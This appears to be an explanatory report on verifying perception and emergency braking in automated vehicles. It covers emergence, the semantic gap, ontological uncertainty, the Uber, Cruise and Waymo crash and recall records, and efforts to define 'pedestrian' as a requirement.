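Engineers who want to verify the parts of a braking system separately and then calculate how safe the whole is need more than facts about each part. Broad wrote that predicting a whole requires knowing both how its parts behave separately and how their behaviour combines, and that neither follows from the other. Two taps that each fill a tank at a known rate may deliver less than the sum of those rates when both are open, for instance because they draw on the same pipe.

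Suppose a detector misses a person in 10 percent of frames. The system looks at three frames and fails to brake if the detector misses the person in at least two of them. If the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent. If the misses coincide, so that the detector misses the person in all three frames or in none, it is 10 percent. Other patterns give other results, with the same miss rate in each frame:

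| How the misses are related | Probability that the system fails |
|---|---|
| They never fall on the same approach | 0% |
| They are independent | 2.8% |
| Most of them happen in the dark | 6.4% |
| All three frames miss, or none does | 10% |
| They always come in pairs | 15% |

In the middle row's scenario, one approach in ten takes place in the dark. The miss rate per frame is 55 percent in the dark and 5 percent otherwise, and misses are independent within each condition. The average miss rate is still 10 percent per frame, but the system fails on 57 percent of the dark approaches.

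To calculate the system's failure rate, engineers need the probability of each combination of hits and misses. Three frames have eight combinations, and since the probabilities add up to 1, seven of them must be known. The miss rates of the individual frames are only three numbers, so a supplier who has verified only those has not verified the brake. The failure rate is still not emergent in Broad's sense, because engineers can calculate it by addition once they have the seven probabilities.

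The engineer Nancy Leveson argues in her book *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is "a system property, not a component property", as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). According to the trade magazine *Control*, she also observed that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". For example, a car could hit a pedestrian without any part being faulty. The detector stays within its permitted miss rate, the tracker waits for five consistent frames as designed, and the brakes work, but the person steps out from behind a van too late for the tracker to get five frames.

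Proofs about components have the same limitation. Rushby points out that even if components A and B together provably guarantee property P, and A and C together guarantee property Q, all three together may violate P, because C can disturb the interaction between A and B. For example, a detector and a tracker might together confirm any visible person within half a second. If another program on the same processor uses too much processing time, frames arrive late and confirmation takes a full second. The proof about the detector and tracker was correct, but it assumed that they had the processor to themselves. Rushby says this kind of interaction is why the FAA, the US aviation regulator, certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

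Translating a goal for the whole vehicle into goals for its parts is also difficult because, as with Nagel's missing terms, the parts may lack the terms in which the goal is stated. The top goal of an automated car might be to avoid collisions, but "collision" has no meaning in a description of the brake or the steering alone. Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, looked for cases in which engineers can at least partly decompose such goals. They derived safety goals for the main subsystems of a semi-autonomous vehicle, then monitored both these and the system-wide goals while an implementation of the vehicle was running. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the system's goals but missed others, and Black and Koopman concluded that the smaller goals did not fully cover the original one. Monitoring at both levels did reveal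 some errors, so partial decomposition is useful even though it cannot replace checks on the whole system. Rushby considers their view of how local goals combine too simple, given how components interact.

### The semantic gap

Even a system verified as a whole may do the wrong thing if its specification leaves out part of what people wanted. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between intended and specified functionality the semantic gap. For example, the seemingly clear instruction "brake for pedestrians" does not settle what to do about someone standing on the kerb with one foot in the road. A human driver would use experience to decide.

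Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes. The system's surroundings are too varied and changeable to describe completely. The system itself is complex and may change through use. It also takes over decisions that used to depend on human interpretation and ethical judgement, so the specification has to cover matters that nobody needed to write down for a human driver.

A network can learn a function that nobody has specified, but Burton and colleagues argue that engineers must then show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. In their example, a detector gives part of a frame a probability of 83 percent for "pedestrian". In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives the same object 26 percent for "human" and 67 percent for "road sign". Without a definition of a pedestrian, a program could easily flag the jump but could not establish which frame the detector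 had got right.

An exact formula does not remove the gap either. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the task of verifying an emergency brake as showing that

EB(S) ⊆ S

where S is a set of states known to be safe and EB(S) contains the states that result when the brake acts in them. The condition is that braking never takes the car out of the safe set. The brake, however, acts on the car's internal model of the street. If the detector has missed a person, the car may be in a safe state according to its model and about to hit someone in reality. Rueß and Burton recognise that failed detection and misclassification can cause accidents, and their formula applies only on the assumption that somebody can identify S.

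Complexity is a common explanation for the gap. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call the gap a direct consequence of system complexity. They define a complex system as one whose behaviour "would not be predicted" from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. This definition, read literally, is much stronger than Bedau's, and a detector doesn't satisfy it, since its weights and arithmetic are enough to predict every output. The definition makes more sense as a remark about what engineers can predict in practice, and Burton and McDermid link it to a lack of knowledge.

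Even on that reading, complexity cannot be the whole explanation. A ten-line program that opens a gate for pedestrians has a semantic gap if its programmers never decided whether to admit wheelchair users. Rueß and Burton's account supports this, because it attributes semantic gaps to the task and its surroundings, whatever technique engineers use, and treats the weaknesses of particular learning methods as a separate problem.

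A simpler network would therefore be easier to analyse but would do little to narrow the gap. Restricting the task helps more. Burton and colleagues describe developers limiting automated driving to certain stretches of motorway in certain weather, or to mapped districts of a city, and accepting a less useful function as a result. NHTSA's track tests restrict the task further by replacing the pedestrian with a mannequin.

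### Does "emergent" only mean "not yet explained"?

Rushby doubts that the concept of emergence adds much. He argues that weak emergence is "just a reflection of ignorance", and that a property counts as emergent only until somebody explains it. Traffic jams look emergent in a model in which cars drive at their preferred speeds, but they follow from the model once it includes the rule that faster cars cannot overtake in heavy traffic and have to brake. Broad's best example likewise stopped counting as emergent when quantum mechanics began to explain how chemical compounds form.

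Other philosophers have raised the same objection. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's 2013 argument that Bedau's definition describes the state of our knowledge rather than a feature of the world. Bedau had already responded to this objection by arguing that whether a derivation without simulation exists is a mathematical fact, which does not depend on whether anyone has found one. But he conceded that he knew of no proof that such a derivation is impossible for the R pentomino, and his evidence was that nobody had found one.

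Rushby's objection is largely right about the behaviour of a particular detector. Nobody has shown that its misses can't be derived without running it, and engineers might one day predict many of them using a better theory of neural networks or a reliable way of reading concepts out of a network's internal activity. It would therefore be a mistake to call these misses emergent and conclude that analysis is pointless. But an engineer who has to approve a brake this year doesn't have such a theory, and has to run the detector to see what it does, as one does with the R pentomino in the Game of Life. Running it on a thousand frames shows what it does on those frames. Any claim about the remaining frames needs either a proof or an argument that they are similar.

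The objection does not affect the claim about meaning. If engineers had a complete theory that predicted every box a detector would draw on every possible frame, they could find out in advance what it would do with a person in a wheelchair or a mannequin in a doorway. They would still have to decide what it should do, because the theory would not specify that.

Rushby describes a version of this problem. A team verifies that its system has properties P, Q and R, but the system fails in operation because it lacks a property S that nobody thought to require. He suggests that the team sometimes overlooks S because it can be expressed only in the language of the whole system, not of its components. Avoiding false braking could be such a property, since false braking is dangerous only when another vehicle is close behind.

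## What is ontological uncertainty, and can it be estimated?

Ontological uncertainty is the possibility that something relevant exists that a model does not represent. A development team can overlook a kind of object as easily as a required property. If its list of categories omits deer, its test set may contain no deer either, and nobody will have asked how often deer step into the road. Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, proposed separating ontological uncertainty from the two types of uncertainty that engineers usually distinguish. Engineers can estimate it, but only by using an expert's guess or a statistical method whose assumptions fit road traffic poorly.

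### Two planets and a third

Gansch and Adee, writing at the car supplier Bosch, imagine a universe that contains only two planets, each so uniform that it behaves like a single point. Newton's laws predict their orbits exactly. An observer could instead record the planets' positions many times and build a probabilistic model of the chance of finding a planet in a particular region of space.

Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains within a given probabilistic model. An observer who knows the exact probability of a planet being in each region still does not know where it is at this moment. This randomness depends on the model, since Newton's equations would give the planet's position. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats the unpredictable appearance of a pedestrian in a car's lane as aleatory.

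Epistemic uncertainty is a known lack of knowledge about a model's accuracy or parameters. The observer has a limited number of sightings, so the estimated probabilities differ somewhat from the true ones, and more sightings reduce the difference. The Newtonian model can also have epistemic uncertainty, because treating planets as points gives slightly wrong orbits if the planets are lumpy. A modeller who knows this can correct the orbits by finding out how the mass is distributed.

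In the two-planet example, ontological uncertainty is the possibility of an undiscovered third planet that neither model includes. If the planets move in a way that contradicts both models because a third planet exists, someone has to rebuild the models to include it, since better estimates for two planets will not fix them.

A pedestrian detector has all three types of uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether someone will step into the road in the next minute is aleatory. If the detector missed 20 of 200 test pedestrians, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 15 percent. This uncertainty is epistemic, and testing on 20,000 pedestrians would narrow the range to less than one percentage point. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) illustrates ontological uncertainty with Volvo's system for detecting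 large animals, which could not detect kangaroos in Australia because of the way they move. The uncertainty was ontological because the system's model of large animals did not fit kangaroos, even though Australians knew about them.

### Why the list is never final

Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, call an environment such as a public road an open context. Such an environment has infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so nobody can describe it completely. It also changes, so something new can appear after the product goes on sale. Adee's example is the e-scooter, which was not part of road traffic a decade earlier.

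Which features of a street are relevant depends partly on the system perceiving it. Metal structures matter to a car with radar, while heat radiation may not matter unless the car has a sensor that responds to it. Replacing a sensor can therefore make the developers' description of the street incomplete, even if the street stays the same.

Testing may not reveal the gap. Poddey and colleagues point out that developers usually derive their tests from the same simplified picture of the world they used for the design. If that picture has no deer in it, the detector passes, and the picture appears to be right. The researchers call this a "misleading argument" and consider it worse than no evidence.

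### A network with a state for the unknown

Gansch and Adee show how a safety analysis can at least reserve a place for unlisted objects. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable and the arrows stand for conditional probabilities. Their example has two nodes, the actual object and the output of a camera-based classifier. The developers expect only cars and pedestrians, but the analysts add a third state, "unknown", for anything else. They assume that 60 percent of objects are cars, 30 percent are pedestrians and 10 percent are unknown. The table gives the probability of each output:

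| Actual object | "none" | "car" | "pedestrian" | "car/pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.045 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| pedestrian | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| unknown | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The "car/pedestrian" column holds the probability mass that the analysts cannot yet divide between the two categories because they don't know the classifier's performance well enough. The probability that a real pedestrian is labeled correctly is therefore between 90 and 95 percent. The classifier itself never outputs "car/pedestrian". The column represents epistemic uncertainty, the "unknown" row represents ontological uncertainty, and the assumed shares of cars, pedestrians and unknown objects represent aleatory uncertainty.

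Suppose the output is "none". Multiplying each object's share by its probability of producing that output gives:

- car: 0.6 × 0.045 = 0.0270
- pedestrian: 0.3 × 0.045 = 0.0135
- unknown: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.0700

The total probability of the output "none" is 0.1105, and 0.07 ÷ 0.1105 is 0.63. Unknown objects are therefore 63 percent of the objects for which the output is "none", although they are a tenth of all objects. The network has no state for an empty road, so the 63 percent excludes times when the classifier reports nothing because no object is present.

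The entries in the "unknown" row mistakenly add up to 0.9 instead of 1. The conference paper and the version dated 2023 have the same figures. Scaling the row so that it adds up to 1 raises the 0.7 entry to 0.778 and the result from 63 to 66 percent. Adding the missing 0.1 to the "none" column also gives 66 percent, while adding it to any other column leaves the result at 63 percent.

The assumed 10 percent matters far more. If unknown objects were only 1 percent of the total, with two cars for every pedestrian as before, their share of the "none" outputs would fall to 14 percent. The network can't help choose between 1 and 10 percent. Adee acknowledges in his thesis that figures for ontological uncertainty rest on expert guesses, and adds that if an algorithm could quantify this uncertainty, it would be epistemic "by definition". The network can still be used to work out what a guess implies,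 and it shows that unknown objects can account for most of the unreported ones even when they are a fairly small share of the total.

### Four responses

Gansch and Adee group the countermeasures under four headings, adapted from an older scheme for dealing with faults:

- Prevention avoids the uncertainty, for instance with a simpler design or a narrower operational design domain, such as fenced motorways only.
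- Removal finds gaps and closes them, through safety analysis during development and observation of cars on the road.
- Tolerance keeps the system safe despite the uncertainty, using sensors with overlapping fields of view or components that can detect when they are uncertain.
- Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains and how much will arise later, which helps a company decide whether to release the product.

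They would start with prevention, since it makes the other measures unnecessary where it works, but it cannot be enough in an open context. They expect little from tolerance against ontological uncertainty, because engineers can build in only what they already know. They prefer removal during use, although some car then has to meet the unlisted object before the uncertainty can be removed. They may underrate tolerance, because a lidar returns points from a deer whether or not "deer" is on the list, and a brake that reacts to any large obstacle could use those points.

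Adee's thesis includes an example of uncertainty removal. He began with a causal model, based on expert knowledge, of why a lidar-based detector misses vehicles, with factors including occlusion, reflections and weather. He then used hypothesis tests on labelled data to look for scenes that the model did not explain, which led him to add traffic density as a factor. Adee describes the process as semi-automated. The tests can pick out unusual scenes, but an expert has to work out what the scenes have in common.

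### Counting the kinds seen once

Forecasting needs a numerical estimate, and the safety standard ISO 21448 effectively requires one. The standard covers hazards that arise from the limits of a design rather than from faults. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), it requires developers to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough.

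Simple frequencies cannot provide the number. If 2 percent of the recorded objects are dogs, the estimated probability of a dog is 2 percent, and an animal that nobody recorded gets zero. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the probability that this method overlooks the "missing mass". The most popular way to estimate it comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts, developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War:

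probability that the next observation is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once among them. Suppose test cars record 10,000 encounters with objects, people sort these into 60 kinds, and 12 of the kinds occur only once. The estimate is 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12 percent. A fleet with a million encounters a day would then encounter kinds of object missing from the sample about 1,200 times a day.

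The formula works because we can treat each encounter in the sample as if it came after the other 9,999. Only the 12 unique encounters would then be of a new kind, so the next encounter should have about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being new.

This reasoning requires independent observations from a world that stays the same. Successive camera frames are not independent. One loose horse can appear in many of them, so if frames are counted instead of encounters, the horse will not count as a kind seen once. If the same happened with all 12 rare kinds, the estimate would drop to zero. Traffic also changes over time. A survey made before e-scooters were on sale could have been used to estimate the share of traffic made up of rare vehicles it had missed, but not how common e-scooters would become.

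The method also requires developers to decide beforehand what counts as a kind. In a sample of 10,000 people, sorting by whether they are on foot, on bicycles or in wheelchairs may leave no group with only one member, which gives an estimate of zero. Sorting the same people by posture, clothing and what they are carrying might produce 300 combinations that occur only once, which gives an estimate of 3 percent. If they are sorted by exact outline, every person is unique and the estimate is 100 percent. For an emergency brake, the useful grouping would separate the people whom the detector handles differently, but developers don't know in advance which differences between people affect the detector.

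*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrates this effect with data from motion sensors worn by two people. The paper estimates how much of a system's use falls into states with too few examples in the data. It divides 1,533 five-second recordings first into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, and finally into 78 combinations of activity, tilt and movement intensity. The estimated share of poorly covered use rises with each finer division, although the recordings are the same.

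Pal and colleagues present their measure as an extension of Good and Turing's method, but they calculated these results from observed frequencies, which give unseen states a probability of zero. The recordings also start 2.5 seconds apart, so consecutive recordings share half their data. The results are good evidence that the definition of a state matters, but they do not test the Good-Turing estimate.

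Even a sound estimate covers only the total probability of unseen kinds, so it does not distinguish a new sort of plastic bag from a new vehicle with a child on it. There may also be very many hazardous situations, each rare. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that discovering enough of them before release might then be too expensive.

### A separate type, or a gap in the model?

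Gansch and Adee separate ontological from epistemic uncertainty because the remedies differ. Testing with more pedestrians improves the estimate of a miss rate, but it does not add a missing category, such as deer, to the model. To add one, developers have to study the environment again and extend the model. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that the two types have "blurred boundaries". Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness, and that new behaviour is more surprising in the ontological case. They suggest conditional entropy, a measure of the information a model lacks about the system, as a formal expression of surprise. But calculating it requires a probability for every state, and nobody has probabilities for the states missing from the model.

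In the planet example, the model of two point masses leaves out both the lumps in the planets and the third planet, but the modeller knows only about the lumps. The uncertainty about the third planet is therefore ontological. It becomes a known lack of knowledge as soon as an astronomer suspects a third planet and starts looking for it, even though nothing in the sky has changed.

*Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, avoids this problem by keeping only two types of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic, and rating awareness on a separate scale. The scale runs from no uncertainty, to a known lack of knowledge, to a lack of awareness, to an inability to become aware. Recent surveys also use only two types. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) counts doubt about where a model is valid as epistemic uncertainty, and *Uncertainty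 in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) does the same for traffic conditions that a model represents inadequately.

In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, Fauriat (2026) defends the third type. He argues that whatever a model leaves out does not widen its error bars, because it does not appear in the calculation. A procedure for checking whether the model is complete would not solve this, since it would need its own finite list of things to check. He instead recommends habits such as imagining in advance how a project might fail and inviting critics to attack it. His argument rules out a proof that a list of categories is complete, but it allows for evidence that a list is inadequate, such as the unexplained scenes that led Adee to traffic density.

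Safety researchers do not use "ontological uncertainty" consistently. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which classifies reasons for doubting a safety case, follows Gansch and Adee's usage and defines "ontological defeaters" as risks that nobody has yet identified. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) uses "ontological uncertainty" for uncertainty that is inherent in a system and would remain even with complete information, which is closer to aleatory uncertainty.

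The labels matter most when someone reports a result. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers measure uncertainty in language models, observes that many frameworks define epistemic uncertainty as everything that is not aleatory. Suppose a supplier tests a detector on 20,000 pedestrians and reports low remaining epistemic uncertainty. This can be a fair statement about the miss rate under Gansch and Adee's definition, but under the broader one it also implies that no important category is missing from the list, which a test on pedestrians cannot show.

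## What have road crashes and recalls shown about missing or unstable categories?

A test on pedestrians cannot show that a list of categories has a gap, but a crash sometimes does. Investigators can work back from the collision through the software's log and see which category it assigned to an object at each moment. The faults they find are of three kinds:

- a missing category, where the design has no place for the object or for what it is doing
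- a wrong label, where the right category is on the list but the software assigns another one or keeps switching
- a misused label, where the label is right but the software that predicts movement or controls the car responds badly to it.

Most of the documented cases involve more than one of these faults.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software labelled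 the woman and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
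| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software's list of categories included "pedestrian", but the software never gave the woman that label. Each change of label also did harm, because the software then ignored her earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to calculate a speed, so after most changes it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted, the software assigned her the usual goal for that category, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane is to follow the lane. Between 3.9 and 1.5 seconds before impact, she crossed most of the 4.1-metre-wide left lane, while the software predicted that she would either stay still or travel along it.

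The software had a label, "other", for objects it could not identify, much like the "unknown" state in Gansch and Adee's network. But it assumed that these objects did not move, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed, but only if it detected them continuously and kept labelling them as pedestrians.

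The NTSB gives two explanations for why the system did not label the woman a pedestrian. In its account of the data, it says this was because she was not near a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalking. In its analysis, it says that the system could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to jaywalk, and that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The second explanation fits better with the rule for predicting a crossing from speed, which would have been pointless if the software could never label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

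By the time the software detected the danger, the car could no longer stop in time. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Under these limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.3 seconds before impact. At that point the software had just labelled the woman a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

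The system predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in an emergency and then to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking would not have prevented this one, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed to about 56 km/h under Uber's braking limits, or to just under 40 km/h if braking force had built up as fast as Uber later allowed.

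The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking system, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and the system prevented the collision in 17 of them, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

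In the Tempe crash, the software mislabelled the woman, and changes of label were dangerous because it stopped using an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Its list of possible goals also left out a common pedestrian behaviour, crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later added that goal and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. That version differed in several ways, so the result does not show which change would have saved her.

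### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about six metres. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and filed a redacted copy of the review with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

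The robotaxi first detected the woman 38 seconds before hitting her and labelled her correctly. She crossed its lane and stopped in the next one, where a Nissan hit her at 35 km/h, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the robotaxi's software began to label and track her only intermittently. The software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and sent its first braking command 0.05 seconds later. The robotaxi braked because it detected that the space ahead was occupied, though it was not accurately tracking what was there, and it hit her at 30 km/h.

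The software had missed a warning sign while it still labelled the woman correctly. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the paths the software predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her. The planning software checked each path for conflicts with the robotaxi's route, but did not check the two paths against each other. Koopman also criticises the system for acting as if the woman were no longer there, when the Nissan had just struck her a few feet away.

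Analysts disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided her. Koopman concludes that the car had enough time. Exponent wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, when she had just landed in the lane, would have prevented any contact. The Nissan hit her about two seconds before the robotaxi would have needed that command.

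The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, the software chose between stopping at once and pulling over, based partly on where the impact was. Just before the impact, the lidars used for this decision had only the woman's raised leg in view. The software therefore got her position wrong and classified the collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map made the software reject that location as a stopping place. The robotaxi stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved again and stopped only after the software detected abnormal wheel rotation.

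Exponent found that the unstable label did not contribute to the dragging, because the collision software treated all non-vehicles like pedestrians. A stable label would have helped only if the position had also been correct. In the terms of Hoss and colleagues, this was an error of state rather than of classification, and the downstream software acted on it. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covers 950 vehicles, describes a remedy consistent with this diagnosis, an update to the collision software that would have kept the robotaxi stationary. Cruise did not report any change to its object categories.

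### Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

American companies must notify NHTSA of safety defects, and the remedy for a robotaxi is usually new software. Waymo's notices describe less serious events than the deaths and injuries above, and give less detail.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later another did too. Nobody was injured. Waymo attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's movement in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles. It does not report a detection failure or a wrong label.

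Depending on how finely one divides vehicles, the software either misused the correct label "vehicle" for the pickup or lacked a necessary category for vehicles under tow. Counting kinds of object seen only once posed the same difficulty. The second collision also shows a risk specific to fleets, because every car with the same software has the same gap. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by 12 January 2024.

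The utility pole case is closer to a wrong label. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once:

- the pole stood within the road boundaries, with no hard edge on the map between it and the driveable surface
- the perception system gave it a low "damage score"
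- it was in the car's intended path
- there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of the harm from hitting an object. If so, the software detected the pole but gave it the wrong value for a property it was designed to estimate. Waymo corrected the software and the map, and all 672 affected vehicles had the updates by 6 June.

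Waymo vehicles have also collided with chains and gates. NHTSA asked Waymo about seven such collisions, and Waymo reported nine more, all without injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the software detected or responded to the barriers, so it is unclear whether the software assigned the wrong label or misused a correct one. All 1,212 recalled vehicles had received new software by 26 December 2024, more than four months before Waymo decided on the recall.

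Later cases involve an object's state or the condition of the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on before the signals ended. The cars responded to the bus at first, so a missing category is unlikely to be the cause. The software may have lost track of the signals or given another rule priority. All the affected cars had updated software by the time Waymo filed the report in December 2025.

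Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) describes the clearest example of a misused label. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross could slow down without stopping. Every affected car had an interim remedy at the time of the filing.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 2 July, concerns cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The fault could therefore be in how the software used the label, in its failure to assign the right label, or in both.

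The gaps identified in these reports concern what familiar objects were doing, such as a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk or a pickup travelling backwards at an angle. None of the cases clearly involves an object missing from the list, as the deer was in the earlier examples, so adding more object names might not have closed the gaps.

### Missing denominators and selective disclosure

Case reports can show that a fault is possible, but not how common it is. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB does not report how many such people they met, or how often the software changed those people's labels without harm. Unstable labels in nearly every encounter would suggest a basic weakness in the detector, while one case in 100,000 would suggest something unusual about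 the night of the crash.

One crash is too few to estimate a crash rate precisely, even when a company publishes its mileage. Cruise counted the San Francisco collision as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. If collisions occur independently at a constant rate, one in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. The count also depends on which events qualify. NHTSA received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks. Recall figures such as 444 or 1,212 do not help estimate the rate, because they count vehicles with the affected software, not incidents.

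Companies also control much of the evidence. In Tempe, investigators could check the car's movements against Volvo's recorders, but the object labels came only from Uber's system. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that the data were complete. The public version of its review also omits much of the description of the perception software. Waymo entered "not reported" for the cause of the defect in its filings on the pickup, the pole and the barriers.

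By the morning after the collision, Cruise's leaders knew that the robotaxi had dragged the woman. When they briefed regulators that day, they did not mention the dragging and relied on a video to show it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The law firm that investigated for Cruise concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Journalists saw a shorter video that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman.

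Crash reports also omit encounters that ended safely. If a car classifies an unlisted animal as background and the animal happens to leave the road in time, there is no collision to investigate. These reports don't identify missing object categories, but that is only weak evidence that the lists are complete.

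## Can the concept of a pedestrian be written down as a requirement?

With a written requirement, engineers could look for gaps in an object category before a crash reveals them, by comparing a dataset or detector with the requirement. Researchers have tried to write one by mining descriptions of pedestrians from books and photographs, by defining road traffic terms in formal logic, and by taking human eyesight as the standard. Regulators have instead used a mannequin to represent the pedestrian. A program or test team can check a car or dataset against each of these, but none covers the whole concept.

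### A definition in one sentence

In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2018) define a pedestrian as someone within a road who is neither a rider nor the occupant of a vehicle. This settles most cases, but the rest depend on what "within a road" and "vehicle" mean. A person on the kerb is not within the road, although an emergency braking system has to track them before they step off. A wheelchair user is a pedestrian only if a wheelchair is not a vehicle, and ASAM's standard for simulated traffic classes wheelchairs as vehicles.

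Czarnecki and Salay want a specification to list, besides the definition, what the system must perceive about a pedestrian, such as pose, movement and activity, and the conditions that make this harder, such as poor light, occlusion and varied clothing. It should also state, for each driving situation, how far away the system must detect pedestrians and how much uncertainty and delay are acceptable. They call the remaining room for interpretation "conceptual uncertainty" and suggest measuring it by how often annotators disagree. Because of it, developers cannot tell which scenes belong in the training data, and annotators label the same scene differently.

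Companies seldom have a written requirement that defines a pedestrian. The engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) found it difficult to specify a whole perception system, and often worked with high-level measures such as safety and comfort. One engineer said that people set requirements on the sensors, then on the data, the calibration and the precision of the annotation, and that this "somehow should influence the model accuracy". A company can state all of those requirements exactly without defining a pedestrian.

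### Mining the word from books and pictures

*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi et al., 2019) proposed extracting a "universally accepted benchmark" for concepts such as "pedestrian" and using it to find gaps in datasets and models. Later papers from the same group build the benchmark as an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. Existing dictionaries were not detailed enough. WordNet, a lexical database, defines a pedestrian as a person who travels by foot, which leaves out wheelchair users and does not describe what pedestrians look like.

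*A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian* (Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues, 2021) describes how the group built a layered network of terms:

1. They collected words that occur within four words of "pedestrian" in Google's corpus of books, and added related words from dictionaries and other databases. This gave 1,207 different words.
2. A program turned each word into a vector that reflects the contexts in which people use it. The researchers kept the 303 words whose vectors were most similar to that of "pedestrian".
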